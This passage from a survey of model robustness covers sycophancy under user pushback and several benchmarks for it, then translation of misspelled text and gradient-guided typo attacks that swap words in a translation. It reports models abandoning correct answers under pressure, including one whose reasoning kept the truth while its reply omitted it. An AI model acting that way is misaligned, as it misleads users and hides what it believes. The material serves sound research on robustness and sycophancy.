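Proposing a specific wrong answer was among the most effective objections for every model, and claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall. The researchers attribute half of all failures to self-doubt and social conformity. But they assigned these causes mainly by the type of objection, and three of the eight objections count as social pressure while only one counts as a misleading suggestion. Social pressure was the weakest kind per objection, with about 112 failures, compared with 155 for misleading suggestions and 169 for self-doubt.

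A repair that raised GPT-4o's average score over all questions from 71.3% to 74.8% in the 2025 study did not help here. The repair adds the model's estimated confidence in each answer to the conversation. The reasoning models' confidence was high whether their answers were right or wrong, and it barely predicted errors. GPT-5.1 scored 98.5% without the repair, 98.3% with it and 98.9% with random numbers in place of its confidence. These differences are too small to show that random numbers help, since GPT-5.1 also scored 98.9% without any repair in the main experiment.

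### Longer arguments

A stubborn person who responds to what the model says is a harder test than eight fixed messages. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to play such a person for up to 25 turns. The LLM argued for a false belief, such as that weight sensors in the road control traffic lights, and had to find a new argument each time. A second LLM judged whether the tested model had adopted the belief. The table shows how often this happened in 100 conversations about false facts and in 100 about stereotypes.

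| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include between 2 and 8 questions per model on which the model did not state the truth at the start. Errors by the judge may also inflate the later figures, because a conversation ends the first time the judge reports a collapse. If the judge wrongly reported a collapse on 1% of turns, 22% of conversations in which the model never gave way would be counted as collapses by turn 25. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 sampled turns. Even so, judging errors of that size could not explain most of the collapses over false facts, many of which came within five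 turns.

Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave way and its reasoning could be read. In 50% to 89% of these turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so the model had not been persuaded. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning about the traffic lights called agreeing a lie and planned a correction, but its reply left the correction out.

### When the answer should change

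MT-Consistency and SPINE contain only Should-Not-Change cases. The model starts with a correct answer and the user never offers good evidence against it, so a model that refused every correction would get a perfect score. MT-Consistency also has no round in which the user asks again without objecting. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, added this control by replaying each conversation with the objection deleted. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

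Huang and Zhang then examined whether users' objections made models' answers more or less accurate. When a user disputed its arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work. When the user stated the opposite answer as an opinion, Haiku gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. If only changed answers were counted, the two models would appear to have the same failing.

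How often the models changed their verdicts also depended on the kind of objection. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten models, the ranking for stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking for disputes.

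Models that resist users' suggestions can also fail to learn from good evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) suggested answers to multiple-choice questions. Half the suggestions were correct where the model had been wrong, and half were wrong where the model had been correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, such as a textbook or an expert, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Together, the figures suggest that Opus 5 is reluctant to change its answer for anyone, although it looks much better than Sonnet 5 on user suggestions alone. Telling models not to be sycophantic similarly made them less likely to adopt suggestions from both users and reliable sources.

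Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trained four small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, this training lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave up correct answers by 33 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer after reading a passage that contained the evidence also fell, by 54 points.

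Niu and Bansal treated the two abilities separately, with one loss for edits that should change the reply and another for edits that should not. Ma and colleagues trained models on both together, using examples of keeping an answer despite unsupported objections and examples of accepting evidence. This improved both abilities on three of the four datasets for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only one for Qwen3-8B, which had been the hardest to sway before training. On the other three, Qwen3-8B changed its answer after unsupported objections more often than before.

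## Translation of misspelled text

A typing error doesn't change what a sentence means, so a translation model should translate "The waether is nice" the same way as "The weather is nice". If the error makes the translation worse, the model is oversensitive. Translation is a demanding test of oversensitivity because nearly every input word affects the output, whereas a question-answering model can misread most of a paragraph and still find the answer.

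Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems that differ in how they process words. The systems translated transcripts of TED talks from French, German and Czech into English.

- **char2char** reads and writes one character at a time.
- **Nematus** splits rarer words into pieces called subwords, as Niu and Bansal's modified VHRED did.
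- **charCNN** keeps words as units but computes the vector for each word from its letters. It does this with a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the word.

Unlike a system with a fixed list of whole words, all three can process spellings that weren't in their training data, so one might expect them to cope with typing errors.

### Five kinds of error

Programs made four of the five kinds of error. The fifth came from people.

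| Error | Example | Words affected |
|---|---|---|
| Swap of two neighbouring letters | noise → nosie | All with four or more letters |
| Middle letters scrambled | noise → nisoe | All with four or more letters |
| All letters scrambled | noise → iones | All |
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | noise → noide | All |
| Natural error | selbst → sebst | About 40% in the German test |

Swaps leave the first and last letters in place. Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so for the natural errors they compiled lists of real misspellings. The French list came from Wikipedia's edit histories, the Czech one from essays by non-native speakers, and the German one from both kinds of source. They then replaced every word in the talks that had a listed misspelling, choosing one at random if there were several. The German list covers only 1,344 words,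 but many of them are common.

The table gives BLEU scores for German to English.

| System | Clean text | Swaps | All letters scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

One swap per word lowered charCNN's score by almost three quarters. Natural errors did less damage, but they affected far fewer words, so the table does not show that a single natural error does less damage than a swap. Reading individual letters helped char2char only a little. It kept more of its score than Nematus, but its translations were still mostly useless.

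### The Cambridge passage

People can read text with many such errors. A well-known internet passage claims that, according to research at Cambridge, "it deosn't mttaer in waht oredr the ltteers in a wrod are" as long as the first and last letters are right. Belinkov and Bisk gave a German version to a native speaker who did not know the passage, and the speaker translated it without trouble.

The three systems failed in different ways. Nematus copied most of the scrambled German words into its output. Char2char repeated a phrase about the most important features of Cambridge University, and charCNN produced fluent nonsense about crude oil and recycling. Google Translate also produced unintelligible text when tested in February 2018.

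This human comparison is weaker than Jia and Liang's because it used one reader and one passage. It also covers only scrambling that keeps the first and last letters in place. A sentence in which every word looks like "iones" would slow any reader down. Belinkov and Bisk included that condition as an extreme case, and their tests with swaps and natural errors are fairer.

### Correcting the spelling first

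Belinkov and Bisk tested whether a spell-checker could repair misspelled input so that the translation model would not need to change. They corrected the text with Google's spell-checker, accepting the first suggestion for every error it found, and then translated it with Google Translate.

| Source language | Clean text | Natural errors | After spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
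| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

The checker recovered less than a third of the loss in French and German and made the Czech translations slightly worse. Czech words have many endings, so the checker often listed many forms, and choosing the right one requires understanding the grammar of the sentence.

### Ignoring the order of letters

Belinkov and Bisk's first repair makes scrambling harmless by design. Their meanChar model represents a word w with n letters by the average of its letter vectors:

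v(w) = (1/n) · Σ e(cᵢ)

Here e(cᵢ) is the vector for the letter in position i. An average doesn't depend on order, so "noise", "nosie" and "iones" have the same vector, and the model translates clean and scrambled text identically. In French it scored 34.26 on both, while charCNN scored 1.71 on fully scrambled words.

The drawback is that meanChar can't distinguish real words with the same letters, such as the French "chien" (dog) and "niche" (kennel). On clean text it scored about 8 points below charCNN in French and 7 in German. In Czech it scored only 3.73, compared with 25.99 for charCNN, possibly because Czech expresses so much of its grammar through word forms. MeanChar also didn't help with errors that change the letters themselves. It scored 4.27 on French keyboard typos and 12.58 on natural errors, both worse than charCNN.

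### Training on misspelled text

The second repair was adversarial training, in which Belinkov and Bisk replaced the training text with a misspelled copy of the same size and trained charCNN on that. For mixtures of errors, they chose one kind at random for each sentence. The table gives BLEU scores for French-to-English translation. The last column averages the scores from six tests, including one with only the middle letters scrambled.

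| Training text | Clean | Swaps | All letters scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 | 15.03 |
| Swaps | 39.01 | 42.56 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 | 23.20 |
| Scrambled | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 | 29.60 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.49 | 10.56 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 | 19.10 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 12.45 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 | 15.54 |
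| Scrambled and keyboard | 39.23 | 38.85 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 | 35.51 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 | 35.70 |

Each model learned to handle little beyond the kind of error it was trained on. Training on keyboard typos raised the score on keyboard typos from 8.26 to 38.88 but hardly changed the score on swapped letters. Robustness transferred only from a harder kind of scrambling to an easier one. The model trained on fully scrambled words could translate text with swapped letters, but the model trained on swapped letters scored 2.72 on fully scrambled words. People can read scrambled words without such training.

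Models trained on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors had the best average scores in all three languages. In French, their lead over models trained on the mixture without natural errors was only 0.2 points, but three of the six tests in the average involve scrambling, which both mixtures cover. On natural errors, the model trained with them scored 31.77 and the one trained without them scored 18.71. Training on the three-way mixture lowered the score on clean text by 5.6 points. The resulting model translated the Cambridge passage better than the original systems had, although it mistranslated "order" as "technology".

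Oddly, the model trained only on natural errors did better on misspelled text than on clean text, probably because of the method. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word that had an entry in their lists of errors, so the model rarely saw those words spelled correctly. They also drew the training and test errors from the same lists, and the share of unfamiliar words in the test was about the same with natural errors as without them. The score of 36.00 may therefore largely reflect misspellings that the model had learned as ordinary vocabulary.

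### What the filters learned

The charCNN model could learn to handle scrambled words, which is surprising because its filters detect patterns of letters in a particular order. Each filter covers six neighbouring characters and has a separate weight for each position. If the six weights are equal, the filter adds up the letters regardless of their order.

Belinkov and Bisk measured the variance of the weights across positions within each filter and averaged it over the model's 1,000 filters. Training on scrambled words produced very low variances, so the network had learned something close to meanChar. Training on keyboard typos or natural errors produced high variances, as expected if the filters were detecting specific patterns. The mixed model's variance was in between.

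They suggest that in the mixed model different filters handle different kinds of error. That would explain how one network can deal with all three, but an average over all the filters can't confirm it, because the intermediate value could come from two specialised groups or from 1,000 filters that are all moderately uneven.

### Synthetic errors that did prepare a model for natural ones

In Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, training on artificial errors barely helped models translate text with natural errors. The best French model trained only on artificial errors scored 18.71 on natural errors, compared with 17.42 without any such training. Of the roughly 40 German errors they examined, 34% were phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of the four programs they used to generate artificial errors is designed to produce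 either kind.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on the same TED talks in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). Their programs deleted a letter (whale → whle), inserted one (wxhale), substituted one (whalz) or swapped two (wahle). During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying intact and a 10% chance of each kind of error. They used natural errors only for testing. The table gives BLEU scores for German to English.

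| Words misspelled in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest error rate, the ordinary model lost 21.7 points, and training with synthetic errors recovered 10.9 of them, or 50%. The same training recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech. With 2.4% of the words misspelled, the ordinary model lost only 1.5 points, so the large losses in these studies come from text with far more errors than most people make.

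The German results are the easiest to compare across the two studies because natural errors affected about 40% of the words in both. Belinkov and Bisk's best model trained only on artificial errors recovered about 8% of the loss in German, compared with 50% in the other study.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference to deletions and insertions, which the earlier study had left out. These edits change the length of a word and the distances between its letters, so a model trained on them has to rely less on exact positions. To test this, they removed one kind of error at a time from the German training data. Without deletions, the score on natural errors fell from 23.34 to 14.96, erasing most of the gain. It fell to 18.81 without insertions, 20.23 without substitutions, and only 23.07 without swaps. The large effect of deletions fits the German sample, in which about a third of the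 errors were missing letters.

The amount of noise in training may matter too. Belinkov and Bisk damaged nearly every word and made one fixed copy of the training text, while Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact and generated new errors on every pass. A model that keeps seeing correct spellings is less likely to get worse at translating them, which probably explains why their German score on clean text fell by only 0.7 points. The newer model was also a transformer, whereas charCNN was a recurrent network. Karpukhin and colleagues did not vary the amount of noise or the architecture, so their results don't show how much either contributed. They show that the choice of errors matters when both are fixed.

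### Models that nobody had trained to resist errors

By 2024, developers had largely moved from small translation systems to large pretrained ones. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared four kinds of model. The OPUS models are conventional transformers trained from scratch on a single language pair. NLLB is a translation model for 202 languages, Tower is an LLM adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general LLM. The three open models, OPUS, NLLB and Tower, use no technique meant to protect them against misspellings.

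They corrupted between 10% and 100% of the words in a set of test sentences called FLORES and measured how quickly the COMET score fell. COMET received the correct source sentence, so the errors could not confuse the metric itself. Let d(p) be the change in COMET when a share p of the words contains an error. The researchers fitted a straight line through zero,

d(p) ≈ b · p

and called b the COMET-slope. A slope of −20 means that the model would lose about 20 points if every word contained an error and about 2 points if one word in ten did. For an ordinary least-squares fit,

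b = Σ p · d(p) / Σ p²

Suppose a model loses 10 points at p = 0.5 and 24 at p = 1. Then b = −(5 + 24) / (0.25 + 1) = −23.2. The first measurement alone would give a slope of −20 and the second −24, so b is closer to the second. Heavily damaged versions have the most weight, which makes the measure less informative about text with a few errors.

The table gives the results for English to French.

| Model | Parameters | COMET, clean text | Slope, swaps | Slope, deleted letters | Slope, doubled letters | Slope, keyboard typos |
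|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.2 billion | 87.74 | −71.02 | −64.33 | −47.42 | −73.35 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.11 | −21.81 | −21.56 | −3.60 | −25.07 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.79 | −18.70 | −18.64 | −2.88 | −27.13 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 88.83 | −4.46 | −7.32 | −1.32 | −8.17 |

On clean text, the best and worst models are only 1.1 points apart. With a swap in every tenth word, the slopes imply a loss of about 7 points for OPUS and less than half a point for GPT-3.5. An ordinary benchmark would barely have shown this difference. The models ranked similarly in the seven other translation directions, with OPUS always last. GPT-3.5 was least robust on Korean source text, with a slope of −20.89 for swaps.

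Even a robust model can produce fluent translations that are wrong. As the researchers added more swaps to French text, NLLB's accuracy fell but its English stayed fluent. A reader who sees only the translation may miss these errors, whereas the German words that Nematus copied into its output made its errors obvious.

### Size, languages and subwords

Model size and multilingual training may help, but they can't fully explain why OPUS is weaker than the other models. OPUS is far smaller than the others and the only one limited to two languages. Peters and Martins also tested two multilingual models of nearly equal size, NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters and M2M with 1.2 billion. This smaller NLLB resisted swaps about as well as the version with 3.3 billion, while M2M did nearly as badly as OPUS. Peters and Martins leave the full cause open.

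Another candidate is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the subwords, or tokens, that a model reads. A misspelling may change this split completely. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that when 10% of the text was corrupted, substituting one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. They also trained four models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of the characters replaced, the model that reads individual characters kept 70% of its normal score, while the three that read subwords kept 49% to 55%.

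Splitting words does harm, but it doesn't explain the differences between translation models. Keyboard typos in English raise the OPUS tokenizer's output from 1.25 pieces per word to 2.71, and GPT-3.5's from 1.24 to 2.23. Both models receive badly broken words, but only OPUS fails to handle them. GPT-3.5 splits Korean into very small pieces, many of which survive an error, yet its results on misspelled Korean are its worst. The char2char model, which has no subwords to break, also failed in the earliest of these experiments.

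Large models seem to have learned to work out the intended word from its damaged pieces and the context. The clearest demonstration is *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether LLMs could restore sentences in which every word was completely scrambled. The sentences came from news published between March and August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised, unlike the Cambridge passage, which is all over the internet. GPT-4 removed 95% of the edit distance (the number of single-letter changes that separate two texts) between the scrambled and original sentences. The other models did reasonably well when the first and last letters stayed in place but much worse when they moved.

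GPT-4 could also use scrambled text to answer questions. Cao and colleagues measured its accuracy when it was given the original passage, a scrambled version, and a version with letters replaced at random. The scrambled version preserved 87.8% of the original's advantage over the random one. The researchers could not establish why GPT-4 did so well. They suggest that it may have been trained on a lot of text with errors, or that the ability comes with scale. Both explanations are hard to test because GPT-4's size and training data are secret.

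### Reddit posts and tweets

Artificial errors are easy to control, but much of the interest in this subject is in social media text. Karpukhin and colleagues found that their training made little difference on Reddit posts. BLEU went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. They think spelling is a small part of the problem, because the posts also contain new words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which no single-letter edit would produce.

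Peters and Martins used the same collection of Reddit posts, in which about 2% of the English words are misspelled. For English to French, OPUS scored 77.51 on COMET and GPT-3.5 81.33, a gap of 3.8 points, compared with 1.1 on clean FLORES sentences. The models that are more robust to artificial errors therefore also do better on Reddit posts, but this could be because they handle slang better.

To isolate the errors, the researchers turned to a set of tweets that people had corrected by hand, with changes to about 7% of the English words. They translated both versions of each tweet. No reference translations exist, so they used a trained model that estimates the quality of a translation from the source alone, and calculated

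ΔQE = QE(x_c, y_c) − QE(x_c, y_n)

where x_c is the corrected tweet, y_c its translation, and y_n the translation of the original, uncorrected tweet. A value near zero means that the errors did no harm. For English to German, the loss was 6.54 points for OPUS, 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. The same sentences appear with and without errors, so knowledge of the subject can't explain the difference. Correcting a tweet can also mean spelling out an abbreviation, however, so the test still includes more than typing mistakes.

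They also tried correcting the input first, using a 1.2-billion-parameter language model they had trained to fix spelling. When at least half the English words contained an error, this raised OPUS's COMET scores by more than 40 points for some kinds of error. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse. On clean text, the corrector lowered scores by at most 0.11 points, but on the Reddit posts it lowered every model's score by at least a point. With Tower, for example, it improved 29% of the translations and worsened 35%. Correction helps only when the text contains many errors and the translation model can't handle them itself.

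### Realistic typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, made their artificial errors more like human ones. Their program, MulTypo, uses the keyboard layout of each language. It replaces a letter only with one directly to its left or right on the keyboard, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It puts more errors in long words than in short ones, and never changes numbers or the first letter of a word.

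At least 15 people per language judged whether misspelled sentences looked natural. In English, out of 15 sentences from each program, they rated an average of 10.0 from MulTypo as natural and 4.8 from a program that doesn't account for keyboard layout. MulTypo did significantly better in all 12 languages except Arabic.

The researchers tested 18 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on translation and four other kinds of task. With one model, Gemma 3 4B, they also compared MulTypo with random typos and with real edits from Wikipedia. The table gives Gemma's translation scores on FLORES, based on English, German, French and Hindi.

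| Words misspelled | MulTypo | Random typos | Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.35 | 35.47 | 35.20 |
| 40% | 31.39 | 30.16 | 28.12 |
| 70% | 29.68 | 24.21 | 22.47 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models cope better with realistic errors, perhaps because the training text contained similar ones. MulTypo's errors did less harm than random typos at the two higher rates, although this may be because they are easier to read. For translation, the Wikipedia edits count against the conclusion, since they are the only errors in the table that people really made and they did the most damage. Part of that damage is legitimate, because some of the edits replace a word with one of different meaning, which should change the translation.

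Misspellings reduced translation quality less when translating from English than into it, especially when the other language had little training data, such as Armenian or Georgian. The errors are always in the source text, so models handle misspelled English better than misspelled Armenian. Peters and Martins's results show the same pattern for Tower, whose slope for swaps was −18.70 from English to French and −27.64 from French to English. Tower is based on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text. For NLLB, which was trained on translations in 202 languages, the slopes in the two directions were nearly equal, at −21.81 and −20.75.

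Larger models were usually more robust to typos. With errors in 10% of the words, the average score over all tasks fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. But the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Putting more worked examples in the prompt raised scores but didn't reduce the loss from typos.

The evidence on instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses, is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that tuned models often lost at least as many points as untuned ones. Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA*, found a clear benefit when they repeated Peters and Martins's test on English-to-Spanish translation with a 7-billion-parameter model. At the highest noise level, the tuned version lost a smaller percentage of its BLEU score than the untuned one, by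 18 percentage points for swaps, 21 for doubled letters and 18 for deletions.

The two studies measured different things. A tuned model usually starts from a higher score, so it can lose more points and still keep a larger share of its score. The tuning also differed. The instructions in the Spanish test were mostly about translation and closely related tasks, while Zhao and colleagues tested general-purpose models and averaged over many languages. Tuning plausibly helps most on the task it covers, but neither study tested this.

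Training on deliberately corrupted text still helps LLMs handle noise. Tao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on noisy film reviews. Its accuracy at judging whether a review was positive improved by 5% when a tenth of the characters were corrupted and by 19% when three tenths were, and did not change on clean reviews. They did not test translation.

MulTypo can't handle languages such as Chinese, in which people type the sound of a word and software converts it into characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tests this kind of input in Japanese, but on question benchmarks rather than translation. Replacing characters lowered the accuracy of llm-jp-13B, a model specialised in Japanese, from 61.5% to 53.1%, while writing characters in their wider typographic form lowered it only to 60.9%.

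Published tests of how well the leading models of late 2026 translate misspelled text are hard to find. Misspellings already had little effect on GPT-3.5's translation quality in most languages, so a test that finds a large drop in newer models would probably need languages with less training data, or errors chosen to do as much harm as possible.

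## Attacks that choose what a translation says

In 2017, Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" into "attack them", and the error led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused two words that differ by one character. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite this error in their 2018 study of character-level translation, where they examined whether an attacker could cause such errors on purpose. Random typos make a translation worse in ways nobody controls, but an attacker who can compute the model's gradients can choose typos to try to change a particular word of the translation.

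### Three goals and three losses

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked charCNN, the type of model that Belinkov and Bisk had trained to resist typos. The model translated TED talks from German, French and Czech into English. The attack could replace, insert or delete a letter, or swap two adjacent letters, and it ranked the possible edits with the same gradient estimate that later work used to find universal triggers. The researchers ruled out edits that produced a word in the model's vocabulary, because such an edit could turn "nacht" (night) into "nackt" (naked), and a good translator should then change its output.

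Let J(x, y) be the model's loss on the translation y of the source text x. The attacker edits x to maximize one of three quantities.

| Attack | Goal | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Make the translation worse in any way | J(x, y) |
| Controlled | Remove the word t from the translation | J(x, y_t) |
| Targeted | Put the word t′ in place of t | −J(x, y_t′) |

The controlled attack uses only the loss on the unwanted word, not the rest of the sentence. The minus sign in the targeted attack means that the attacker makes the new word as probable as possible.

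The attacks with harder goals search more carefully. The untargeted attack edits every word once, all at the same time. The controlled attack makes the single best edit, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The targeted attack also works step by step but keeps the five most promising versions at each step. The controlled and targeted attacks may change up to 20% of the characters.

In one targeted attack, the source sentence introduces Dr. Bob Childs as a violin maker and psychotherapist. The program changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", which changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the English translation. The rest of the translation was poor both before the attack, when the model called him a "wizard maker", and after it, when the model called him a "brick maker".

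### Measuring a specific change

A controlled attack should remove one word and leave the others alone, so a large fall in BLEU is no longer a sign of success. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead compare the result with an ideal one. Let T be the original translation, T_adv the translation after the attack, and T_p a copy of T in which a placeholder stands where the unwanted word was. The attack succeeds if

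BLEU(T, T_adv) / BLEU(T, T_p) ≥ α

Suppose the ideal output would score 60 against the original translation and the actual output scores 42. The ratio is 0.7, so the attack counts as a success if α is 0.7 or lower. For a targeted attack, T_p contains the new word instead of the placeholder. An unchanged translation would also pass this test, so the ratio is meaningful only if the unwanted word is gone.

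### Where random edits fall behind

To see how much the gradient helps, the researchers compared their program with one that makes the same kinds of edit at random. The table gives the model's BLEU scores for German after one edit to every word, compared with about 32 on clean text.

| Edit | Chosen by gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | 4.50 | 6.87 |
| Insert a letter | 3.91 | 4.31 |
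| Delete a letter | 5.63 | 5.73 |
| Swap two letters | 4.94 | 4.74 |

Each program ruined the translation, and random swaps did slightly more harm than chosen ones. The model was so fragile that knowing its parameters gave an attacker little advantage.

When the attack had a specific goal, the gradient mattered much more. In the researchers' plots of success rate against α, the gradient-based program was clearly ahead at both removing and replacing words. When it succeeded in removing a word from a German sentence's translation, it had changed 1.9 characters on average, compared with 6.5 for random edits, and it queried the model about 1,900 times per attack instead of 7,800. The two programs still took about the same time, because computing and sorting gradients is slow.

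Success also depends on which word the attacker wants. In most targeted attacks, the new word was the one the model ranked second for that position. When the new word was ranked hundredth, the success rate was less than a tenth of the rate for the second-ranked word. Attackers therefore cannot use these methods to write an arbitrary message into the translation.

### Training on the worst edits

For adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradients to choose new edits for every batch of sentences, then trained on both the clean and edited versions. They matched the mix of edits to real misspellings, since their four kinds of edit account for 80% of the natural errors in German. Training took three times as long as usual. The table gives BLEU scores for German.

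| Trained on | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Letters scrambled | Random edits | Gradient-chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 31.81 | 17.24 | 10.36 | 4.20 | 6.78 | 5.50 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's three-way mixture | 29.22 | 29.78 | 27.83 | 28.88 | 10.30 | 6.14 |
| Random edits | 28.27 | 20.22 | 23.84 | 6.29 | 27.35 | 10.79 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 31.81 | 21.72 | 26.23 | 7.75 | 27.38 | 26.51 |
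| Half gradient-chosen, half natural and scrambled | 31.54 | 31.11 | 23.91 | 28.95 | 26.38 | 25.06 |

Training on gradient-chosen edits protected the model against random edits as well as training on random edits did, without hurting performance on clean German text, but a model trained on random edits scored only 10.79 against gradient-chosen ones. Neither kind of training prepared a model for fully scrambled words. The mixture in the last row, which includes scrambled words, has the best average.

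The last column overstates the difference, because the models were not all tested on the same kind of text. For the models trained on random edits or on Belinkov and Bisk's mixture, the program attacked text that already contained the noise from their training, while for the other three it attacked clean text. All the tests were untargeted, so they don't show whether the training makes it harder to remove or replace a chosen word.

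### When the translation should change

In another targeted attack, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "competition" to "throwaway" in the translation of a sentence about war. Their program did this by changing the German word "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt". No reader could recover the original word from that string, so it is hard to call the translation a mistake. Their rule forbids edits that produce another word in the vocabulary, but it does not require the original word to stay legible.

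Attacks that replace whole words have a worse version of this problem. If an attacker changes "he's very friendly" to "he's very adversarial", an accurate translator will produce something quite different, and the low BLEU score against the old reference will make the attack look successful. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a criterion that measures how much meaning is lost in both the source and the translation. A good attack destroys the meaning of the translation while preserving that of the source.

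They first measure the similarity s_src between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1. They then calculate the share of its quality that the translation lost,

d_tgt = [s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)] / s(y, y_M)

Here y is the reference, y_M the model's translation of the original source, ŷ_M its translation of the altered source, and s the similarity of two texts. If the translation got no worse, d_tgt is zero. Using a share instead of a difference in points makes languages that are easy to translate comparable with hard ones. The attack succeeds if

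S = s_src + d_tgt > 1

which is the same as saying that the translation lost more (d_tgt) than the source did (1 − s_src).

One of their French sentences says that some people reinvest money in more lawsuits. The attack misspelled three words, for example turning "directement" into "dierctement". The source kept a similarity of 0.81 and the translation, now just "de plus.", lost 0.84 of its quality. The sum is 1.65, so the attack succeeded. With the same loss but a source similarity of only 0.10, the sum would be 0.94 and the attack would fail.

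People can judge the similarity, but that is slow and expensive, so Michel and colleagues looked for an automatic metric to use instead. They had people rate pairs of sentences from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning, well written) and compared three metrics with the ratings. chrF, which counts shared short sequences of characters, correlated best with the ratings, at 0.59 in French and 0.50 in English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU.

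These correlations are only moderate, and chrF is misleading for one of the study's own examples. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". A French reader would still recognize the month, but the translation omits it. The source's chrF similarity was only 0.54, because two typos are a large change in such a short sentence, and the measured loss in the translation was zero. The two scores add up to 0.54, so the attack counts as a failure.

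### How much of the damage was legitimate

Michel and colleagues then compared three ways of replacing up to three words in a sentence. The first allows any replacement word, and the second allows only the ten words whose vectors are most similar to the original word's. The third only swaps letters inside a word, or repeats the last letter if no swap works. For the question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?), the three methods replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" (building), "interrogez" (interrogate) and "Puorquoi". The table gives average results for a recurrent French-to-English model that takes whole words as input.

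| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Loss in the translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
| Ten most similar words | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |
| Letter swaps | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |

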